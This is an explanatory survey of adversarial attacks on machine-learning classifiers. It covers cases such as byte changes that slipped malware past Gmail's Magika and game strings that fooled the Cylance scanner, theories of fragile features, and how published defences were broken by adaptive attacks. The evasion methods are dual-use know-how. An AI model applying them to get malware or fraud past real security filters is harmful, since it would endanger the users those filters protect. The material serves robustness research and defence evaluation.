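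An executable file gives the attacker more freedom because data appended after the end of a program usually doesn't affect how it runs. A malware author can therefore add harmless content, much as a spammer adds innocent words. Deployed scanners may also depend on smaller classifiers that are easier to attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on Gmail, where a public model called Magika identifies each file's type and so determines which specialised scanner examines it. By changing 13 bytes, researchers made Magika misidentify malware in 90% of cases, and they could then send malicious files through Gmail. Google worked with them to deploy a stronger version, against which a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The researchers used gradients to find these changes, but they note that a real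 attacker might instead change bytes at random and keep whatever works best.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) published the phishing page study described earlier, in which attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images, as *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the researchers could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to make a real-world adversarial attack.

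The finding is plausible because, as Gilmer and colleagues argued, attackers usually have easier options. But it is weak evidence that optimised attacks never happen. When an optimised file gets past a company's filter, the company sees only a missed detection and may never find out how the attacker made the file.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its case studies distinguish exercises by researchers from real incidents. The table shows four of the cases in which someone misled a classifier with a crafted input:

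| Target | Method | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware scanner | added text strings from a video game to malicious files | researchers |
| Proofpoint email filter | collected the scores the filter left in email headers, then trained a copy to find helpful words | researchers |
| Commercial face identification service | optimised a physical pattern on a substitute model, using EOT | MITRE's own testers |
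| Identity check of a tax system in China | fed videos made from stolen face photographs into a phone's camera software | criminals |

The 2019 Cylance attack resembles the PDF attack with "/Linearized". The researchers noticed that the scanner seemed biased towards a particular game, appended strings from the game's files to malware, and got nearly 90% of 384 malicious files past the scanner. They needed no gradient and left the malware itself unchanged.

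In the tax case, two people bought face photographs and personal details, turned the photographs into moving videos, and used modified phones to send the videos to the identity check in place of the camera's picture. They then registered a shell company and issued false invoices, which brought in about $77 million, according to ATLAS. Like a printed face, the videos were spoofed inputs, but they bypassed the camera, so checks for the flatness of paper or the glare of a screen had fewer signs to detect. A later section covers liveness checks, which try to establish that a real person is present.

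The crimes described here used cropping, blurring and stolen photographs, while researchers carried out the attacks that needed a substitute model.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples. The Act sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so providers have to look to technical standards for measurable requirements.

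The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

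Even then, Article 15 will not directly cover most of the systems in this section. Spam filters and ordinary malware scanners are not on the high-risk list. The list also excludes face checks that only confirm people are who they claim to be, the kind the tax fraudsters defeated. Cars fall under separate vehicle-safety law, and the Act requires only that the EU take its high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

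## Why small changes fool classifiers

PGD and similar attacks find small harmful changes, but they don't explain why almost every input has one. An explanation also has to account for why random noise of the same size does almost nothing, and why a change computed on one network often fools another trained separately. Many researchers had treated adversarial examples as defects of the model, caused by too little training data or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of the cause lies in the data.

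### The argument from fragile features

Their argument has three premises:

1. Ordinary datasets contain features that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. These are called non-robust features.
2. Standard training rewards a classifier for using any predictive feature, however fragile.
3. An attack works by replacing the fragile features of the correct label with those of another label.

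Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that makes a classifier call a dog a plane might tint the dog's picture blue, too faintly for anyone to notice. If classifiers rely on such patterns, they are vulnerable because they have learned something true about the data. This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features.

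Ilyas and colleagues define the terms for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ above 0.
- It is γ-robustly useful if the average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ), over all allowed changes δ, is at least γ, for some γ above 0.
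- It is useful but non-robust if it passes the first test with ρ clearly above 0 and fails the second for every γ of 0 or more.

In an invented example, a program has to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1) using two independent measurements. The ear measurement averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The texture measurement averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker may change the measurements by up to 0.15 in ℓ2 distance.

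| | Ears | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when used alone | 84% | 98% |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after the worst change of 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.45 |

Texture is the better predictor, but an attacker can flip its sign. The most accurate classifier for these data answers "cat" when ears + 40 × texture is positive, and it is right 98.7% of the time. A typical cat scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and an attacker who lowers its texture by 0.15 reduces the score to −1. Under this attack, accuracy falls to about 33%.

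Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem, using two bell-shaped clouds of points. They prove that for a given total amount of variation, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction. Vulnerability comes from a mismatch between how the attacker measures distance, which treats all directions alike, and the data, in which 0.15 is a small change for ears and a very large one for texture. Training against attacks makes the classifier act as if texture were noisier than it is, so it gives texture less weight. A later section discusses whether giving up such features must reduce accuracy.

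The second premise is the least controversial. The loss falls whenever a classifier makes better use of a predictive feature, and it includes no penalty for relying on fragile ones. Training gave weight to the PDF keyword "/Linearized" in the same way.

### Training on images that look mislabeled

The main evidence for the other two premises is an experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network.
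2. Take a training image and choose a target label for it.
3. Change the image with a PGD-type attack until the network gives the target label. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5, the equivalent of moving every colour value by about 2 steps out of 255.
4. Store the altered image with the target label.
5. After doing this for the whole training set, train a new network on the altered images alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unmodified test images with their correct labels.

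Nearly every image in the new training set looks mislabeled to a person. In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the target labels at random, so an animal's visible shape did not predict its label. In the other, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label. If every cat in the training set is labeled "deer", for instance, a network that learned what cats look like to people would label the test cats as deer and score close to 0%.

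| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and insect. The networks scored far higher on normal photographs, although only the tiny changes made by the attack linked their training images to the right answers. Those changes must therefore have contained something that also occurs in real cats or deer.

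Other researchers have repeated the result, though its size varies. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used a smaller network, fixed targets and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and got 23.7%, while 40.4% of the answers followed the visible shapes to the wrong label. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, 33.2% of the answers followed the fragile features and 27.3% followed the visible shapes. A network that receives both signals evidently learns both, and which one dominates depends on the setup.

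Ilyas and colleagues also tested the explanation of transfer by training five network designs on the fixed-target images. Adversarial examples made for the original network more often fooled the designs that had learned more from these images, as measured by their accuracy on normal photographs. This would be expected if some designs pick up the same fragile features more readily than others, although five designs are a small sample.

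### Are the fragile features really in the data?

An attack might also add faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy he examined for the random-target images. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team explains how. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1. Random labels are unrelated to the feature at first. But the attack raises the feature by 0.1 in every image labeled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every image labeled "dog", which creates a slight correlation. A network that learns this correlation will classify normal cats and dogs correctly.

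Fixed target labels rule this out. If every cat image is labeled "dog", its cat feature falls only from 1 to 0.9, so the network still learns to give the wrong answer on normal cat images. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence for fragile features than the 63.3% result.

Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) interprets the adversarial experiment more broadly, as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Wallace trained a network on unmodified images that were all mislabeled, and it also did well on normal test images. For example, a mediocre classifier may label a horse on grass "frog" because many frog pictures are green, and a new network trained on that mistake learns to associate green with frogs. Engstrom and colleagues accept the comparison and say it supports their case, because a network could not learn anything useful from errors that reflected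 only a model's quirks. On both interpretations, a network trained on the altered images picks up what the first network had learned, some of which is fragile.

Nakkiran calls the formal definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all real data. One can build the counterpart by adding to a robust feature a term that responds only to a faint pattern never found in real images. The new feature predicts the label equally well, but an attacker can reverse it by supplying the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but reply that their experiment rules out the possibility that attacks work only through such useless patterns. If they did, a network trained on the fixed-target images would link the useful part of the feature with the wrong label and fail on normal images.

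Two later objections rely on another of their methods, which sorts features using a trained network. The method adjusts a random training image until the network's last internal layer gives nearly the same numbers as it gives for, say, a cat, then labels the result "cat". The new images should contain mostly robust features if the network has had adversarial training, and mostly fragile ones if it has had ordinary training.

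Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggested that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than being meaningless statistical accidents. To check this, they trained networks on the altered images described earlier, which should teach only fragile features, and tested them on images that should contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks would do no better than guessing.

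With random targets, the networks scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 24% to 31% on the nine ImageNet classes. Fixed targets were a stricter test because visible features should have pushed the score below chance. The networks still scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, a slim margin over chance, and 22% to 24% on ImageNet, a larger one. Some fragile features are therefore probably parts of ordinary ones, and the attack changes a part of the pattern too small for a person to notice.

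Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a more serious challenge to calling these features "useful". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they argue that a feature that truly describes an image should help any method of learning from images, not just training with labels. They tried three methods that need no labels: matching differently cropped or recoloured copies of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. They trained networks with each method on the sorted images, then added a simple linear classifier to measure how much each network had learned.

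On CIFAR-10, robust features alone gave at least 79% of the accuracy that full images gave, whichever learning method the researchers used. Fragile features alone gave as little as 31%. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

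This limits the original claim without refuting it. Training without labels does not push a network to rely on faint patterns that are useful mainly for predicting labels, so its failure to use them does not show that the patterns are absent. But if networks trained on the same images in different ways share so few weaknesses, the tendency of similar data to produce similar fragile features cannot fully explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

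The problem has also proved hard to fix by cleaning the data. Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on the robust images produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network kept 42.2% accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network that had guided the sorting kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had developed fragile features of its own, and argue that a feature depends on how a network processes an image as well as on the image. This weakens the idea that fragile features are part of a dataset and can be removed from it.

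### Attacks that contain no features

The third premise, that attacks install another label's features, is true of standard attacks but not of all possible ones. Nakkiran set out to build adversarial examples that fool one network and no other. He trained a target network and ten more of the same design, each from different random starting weights. His attack then minimised

loss of the target network on the wrong label + average loss of the other ten on the correct label

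so that the altered image had to fool the target while the others still classified it correctly. He tested the results on a new network that had played no part in the attack.

| Attack (ℓ∞ budget of 8/255) | Fooled the target | Fooled the new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% |

He then repeated the mislabeled-images experiment with these examples. The new network got only 2.5% of normal test images right, and 75.9% of the time it relied on the visible shapes and chose the wrong label. The changes had fooled the target network but contained nothing another network could learn from, which makes them bugs in the target network.

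Nakkiran showed that a network can be fragile even when its data have no fragile features. In his example, every image is all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, but became fragile later in training as it bent its decision boundary around the mislabeled examples.

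Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from features. They argued that fixing a model's bugs will not be enough as long as some adversarial examples do. This claim is weaker than their paper's title suggests, but the evidence supports it. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer between models and that models trained on them learned nothing useful, which fits their explanation of transfer.

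Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They trained four extra copies of a network from different random starts and compared the copies' average output on an image before and after an attack. A score of 1 means that the output changed as much as it usually differs between two normal images with the original and altered images' labels. A score near 0 means that the output barely changed, so the attack exploited a quirk of one network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

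One test supports this division, since a real feature, such as a cat's face, should survive random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts. The researchers applied these changes, as they had in training, to two sets of attacked CIFAR-10 images, both made with a large budget of 16/255. Of the ordinary PGD examples, 95.1% kept their target label. Of the examples made with Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% did, and 85.7% went back to the original picture's label.

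The next table shows how many successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks scored below 0.10, the loosest of the researchers' three cut-offs for a bug. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
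| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

At the common perturbation budget of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on an ordinary network changed features that other copies of the network also used, so Ilyas and colleagues were right about the standard case. Bugs matter most for the smallest changes and, more surprisingly, for adversarially trained networks, although attacks on those networks succeed much less often.

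The two weaknesses also respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation removed many of the bugs, but the average change needed to add another label's features stayed at about 3 steps out of 255, the same as with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised it to about 13 steps.

The measure assumes that copies of a network learn the same features. If one copy found a real pattern that the others missed, an attack on that pattern would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues also say that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, so the exact percentages matter less than the trend.

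### Linearity and interference

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are roughly linear, so thousands of tiny aligned changes add up. This explanation does not depend on fragile features. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli object in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that it does not explain why attacks with many steps beat attacks with one. If a network were nearly linear across the full range of allowed changes, a single step would work as well.

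A large number of inputs does not by itself make a classifier easy to fool. Doubling the pixels doubles the effect of an aligned change on a linear score, but it can also double the gap between the scores of a typical cat and a typical dog, because that gap is a sum over the same pixels. In 2016, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed instead that small changes succeed because the decision boundary tilts until it lies close to the data along directions in which the data vary little. This happens in the cat-and-dog classifier above, which is linear and has only two inputs but puts a weight of 40 on a measurement that hardly varies. Linearity explains how small changes add up, and fragile features help explain why the classifier learns the weights it does.

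A more recent proposal is that the vulnerability comes from how networks store what they learn. A layer that outputs 100 numbers can represent many more than 100 features if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, works well on ordinary inputs, where only a few features are active at once, but each active feature interferes slightly with the readings of the others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that attackers exploit this interference.

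As in the linear case, many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a layer of 100 numbers stores 1,000 features in random directions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.08, positively or negatively. If the directions didn't overlap, changing 999 of the features wouldn't affect the reading of the remaining one. Because they do, an attacker who changes each of the 999 by only 0.05, choosing each sign to raise that reading, can increase it by about 999 × 0.05 × 0.08, or 4.0.

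On this view, a network could be fragile even if each of its features were meaningful and robust by itself. The paper precisely controlled the amount of superposition only in artificial tasks, but it found similar patterns in one image network trained on CIFAR-10. These results show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not how much of large classifiers' vulnerability it causes. Comparisons with a toy network without superposition can also exaggerate the effect, because a one-layer network that gives every feature its own direction has no interference for an attack to exploit.

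### Theorems about high dimensions

Some researchers have tried to prove that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples, using a fact about spaces with many dimensions. If a region fills half of the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images, where every colour value is between 0 and 1, more than 99% of the cube lies within an ℓ2 distance of 1 of that region, whatever its shape. That distance is very short, since two random points in the cube are typically about 22.6 apart.

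Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to classifiers. Let U be the highest density that the images of a class reach anywhere in the cube, where images spread evenly over the whole cube would have a density of 1. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, the chance that a random image of the class is correctly labeled and has no adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε is at most

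U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 0.7%, so at least 99.3% of the images are either already misclassified or vulnerable. The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works.

The theorem's guarantee is useful only if U is not too large. Photographs fill only a minute part of the cube, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Suppose images of cats were spread evenly over a region in which each colour value could take only half of its range, an assumption that strongly favours the theorem. U would then be 2^3072, about 10^925, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random images. U is presumably much larger for real photographs, so the theorem does not show that adversarial examples are inevitable for them.

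Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, instead assumed that a smooth function generates images from lists of random numbers with bell-shaped distributions. If a classifier splits these lists into two equally likely classes, at least 95% of them lie within a distance of 2 of a list in the other class. For comparison, two random lists of 100 numbers are typically about 14 apart. A smooth generator turns a small change in the list into a small change in the image, so most images would have a similar image with a different label. The result is weaker when the generator is less smooth, because a change of 2 in the list could then make an obvious difference to the image, such as turning one animal into another.

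Both theorems apply to any way of dividing images into classes, including the way people do it. If photographs met the theorems' assumptions closely enough for the guarantees to cover changes too small to see, most photographs would have a nearly identical neighbour that people label differently, and they plainly don't. The theorems therefore describe a real danger of high dimensions, but something about photographs or human vision avoids it, and the theorems do not explain why networks fail to avoid it too.

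### The dimension hypothesis

Salvatore and colleagues also attribute adversarial examples to high dimension, but they look at the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 90%. They hypothesize that each class's set extends in almost every possible direction, so any picture lies close to the "cat" set, the "truck" set and all the others.

To sample the set, they start from an image of pure random noise and follow the gradient until the network's probability for the chosen label passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples spread along, using the participation ratio:

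dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their main directions. If 20 directions have equal variance and the others have none, the result is 20.

| Network | Natural images of a class | Images the network accepts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | about 10 | about 3,060 of 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | about 10 | about 250 |
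| ImageNet, ordinary training | about 20 | over 130,000 of 150,528 |
| CLIP, full-size images | about 20 | over 135,000 of 150,528 |

A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, estimated about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the ordinary network's set. The set of images that CLIP matched to a string of random letters was as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples from both looked like noise.

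A simplified model shows why dimension might matter. Suppose the accepted set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the set is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + [the larger of 0 and √(d/6) − R]²

where R is the ellipsoid's average radius, computed as a root mean square. Each dimension that the set lacks adds 1/6 to the first term. In the researchers' simulation for CIFAR-10, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. The corresponding distances are about 22 and 7. Even the shorter one is about four times the largest ℓ2 change that a budget of 8/255 allows, so the simplified model shows the direction of the effect and does not reproduce real attacks.

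The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had accepted sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those sets. Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. In the most robust networks, a few samples from the classes whose accepted sets had the fewest dimensions looked like recognisable dogs, horses and deer.

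This evidence is correlational. None of the networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its accepted sets, so the comparison cannot show that lower dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training could produce both the lower dimension and the robustness.

The sampling method also makes the correlation hard to interpret. Random noise already spreads along nearly all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, the program needs to change the noise only slightly before the probability passes 90%, so the samples keep the noise's high dimension. If the network is hard to fool, the program has to change the image a lot, and the samples can end up concentrated in fewer directions. The measured dimension may therefore partly result from how easily the network is fooled, which the hypothesis is supposed to explain. The distances come from the same procedure, so they are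 not independent confirmation, although the researchers found that distances measured from natural photographs followed nearly the same pattern.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 to 20 dimensions describes photographs in a dataset, while a person would also accept drawings, unusual lighting and noisy pictures as cats. A fairer comparison would probably not close the gap between 20 and 3,060, because it is so wide. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could reduce the dimension of a network's accepted sets by some means other than adversarial training, then measure whether the network had become harder to attack.

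## Measuring robustness with attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so researchers attack each test input and count the ones the classifier still gets right. Some of these have adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those test inputs. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound (see the section on certified robustness).

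Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly. One attack fools it on 300 of them, which leaves 60% accuracy, and another fools it on 280, which leaves 62%. If 80 of the second attack's successes are on pictures that the first one missed, 380 pictures have a known adversarial example and the estimate falls to 52%. The test pictures are also only a sample, and with 1,000 of them, chance typically shifts a figure near 50% by about 1.6 percentage points.

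A defence can raise measured robust accuracy by removing adversarial examples, or merely by making them harder for the attack to find.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a classifier has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow, but its adversarial examples still exist. In the earlier linear classifier with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, a change of 8/255 aligned with the weights flips the label of a picture whose score is 0.5 above the threshold.

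Rounding a classifier's score to four decimal places changes almost no labels, but it makes the score flat between tiny jumps, so the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, so the picture never leaves its starting point. Robust accuracy measured with PGD therefore rises to nearly the clean accuracy, even though a change aligned with the unrounded score's gradient still flips the label.

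An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient. Without knowing about it, an attacker can still raise a single pixel value by 8/255, which changes the score by about 0.0003, or three rounding steps, and reveals the sign of that pixel's weight. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to show that an attack without gradients can beat one that relies on them.

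Real classifiers have had the same problem. Biggio and colleagues used altered PDF files to attack small neural networks whose scores were nearly flat, and defensive distillation seemed robust until Carlini and Wagner changed the attack's objective.

### Nine defences from 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all with unproven claims of robustness against white-box attackers. Seven depended on masked gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and the other partially. The table shows some of the results.

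| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations, strongest version | over 60% | 0% |

The last row uses an ℓ2 budget on ImageNet, and the others use an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The partially successful attack was on Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

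Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds six of them. A slight change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is missing, as in the rounding example. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the classifier's answer, but replaced each jump with a gradual slope when they computed the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a defence cleans up a picture and returns something close to the original, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step weren't there.

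Random resizing and padding masks the gradient in a different way, because a gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next. The attack overcame this with expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging method used to make the 3D-printed turtle. The defence's developers had dismissed an attack covering a large number of random choices as computationally impossible.

Two of the nine defences did not mask gradients. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which the next section explains, kept 47% accuracy against perturbations of about 8/255. A variant also withstood the attacks, but its developers had claimed only 16% accuracy at half that perturbation size.

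Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

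The original tests of thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. With adversarial training, the defence kept 80% accuracy against a direct attack but only 67% against adversarial examples made using a different model.

### Thirteen defences from 2020

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Almost no developers tested their defences this way in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. To find out whether these better tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and got past every one. Most of the defences made the classifier no more robust. The developers of twelve defences accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

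| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

These figures are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, except those for ensemble diversity, where the budget was 0.01. A later section covers several of the other defences, which try to detect adversarial examples.

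The attack on ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, shows how far an upper bound can fall without any new idea. Its developers had run PGD for only 10 steps. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

1. Steps three times as large reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%.
2. Running 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%.
3. Attacking each picture three times reduced it to 7%.
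4. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original, reduced it to 5%.
5. Repeating that attack on the remaining pictures reduced it to 0%.

The error-correcting defence, which combines several networks trained on different yes-or-no questions, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attack can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which limits any classifier to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a simple calculation could have shown that the reported figure was too high. The code took logarithms in a way that made the gradient unreliable. Removing those steps and improving the attack's loss brought accuracy below 20% with a pixel limit of about 8/255, and repeated attacks aimed at each wrong label brought it below 5%.

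Some of the defences made adversarial training worse. An adversarially trained network with ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, kept 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone kept over 40% on the same kind of network. The attack used during training was probably too weak, since a classifier that trains only on weak adversarial examples does not learn to resist strong ones. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other pictures, scored within 1.4 percentage points of the same network without it.

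Tramèr and colleagues attacked each defence in a similar way. They read the paper and the code, looked for the part the defence relied on most, and attacked that part with the simplest method that might succeed. They paid most attention to the loss, because an attack can raise a badly chosen loss without getting closer to a wrong label. If the attack failed, they used the failure to form a new guess about the defence. None of the techniques was new, but no single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, so the researchers concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

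### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard test can still catch many errors. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that runs without any tuning by the user:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best picture so far.
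- **Targeted APGD-DLR** is the same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also for nine wrong labels.
- **Square Attack** uses only the classifier's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per picture. Because it needs no gradient, it can succeed where masking defeats the other three.

The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, fixes a weakness in cross-entropy. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a score of 10 and the next two labels 8 and 5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of its answers, but the probability of the correct label becomes so close to 1 that a computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The basic version of the DLR loss is

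−(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The DLR loss is −(10 − 8) / (10 − 5) = −0.4 both before and after multiplying the logits. In tests on 43 defended models, the average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR. Replacing ordinary PGD with the automatic version lowered the estimate by only one or two percentage points.

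Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Each ranking fixes the dataset, norm and budget. The budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Developers therefore can't improve their position by choosing a weak attack or a convenient budget, and researchers can compare models without repeating each other's work. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises the leaderboard for leaving out ordinary models, which makes it hard to see how much a defence reduces clean accuracy.

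A fixed test is weak because a defence can resist it by accident or design. Talluri's survey of the field, *AUTO-ART* (2026), describes an attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Guo's attack targets classifiers in which the gradient of one part of the loss dominates the gradients of the others.

### Input purification

Input purification is meant to remove an adversarial change before the picture reaches the classifier. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, two defences from 2018, worked this way. Newer versions use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures step by step and are used in many image generators.

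The defence adds a chosen amount of noise to the input to mask the adversarial change, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned picture. Too little noise leaves some of the adversarial change in place, but too much destroys the content, and the model may produce a picture of something else. Unlike with adversarial training, developers don't need to retrain the classifier for each new attack.

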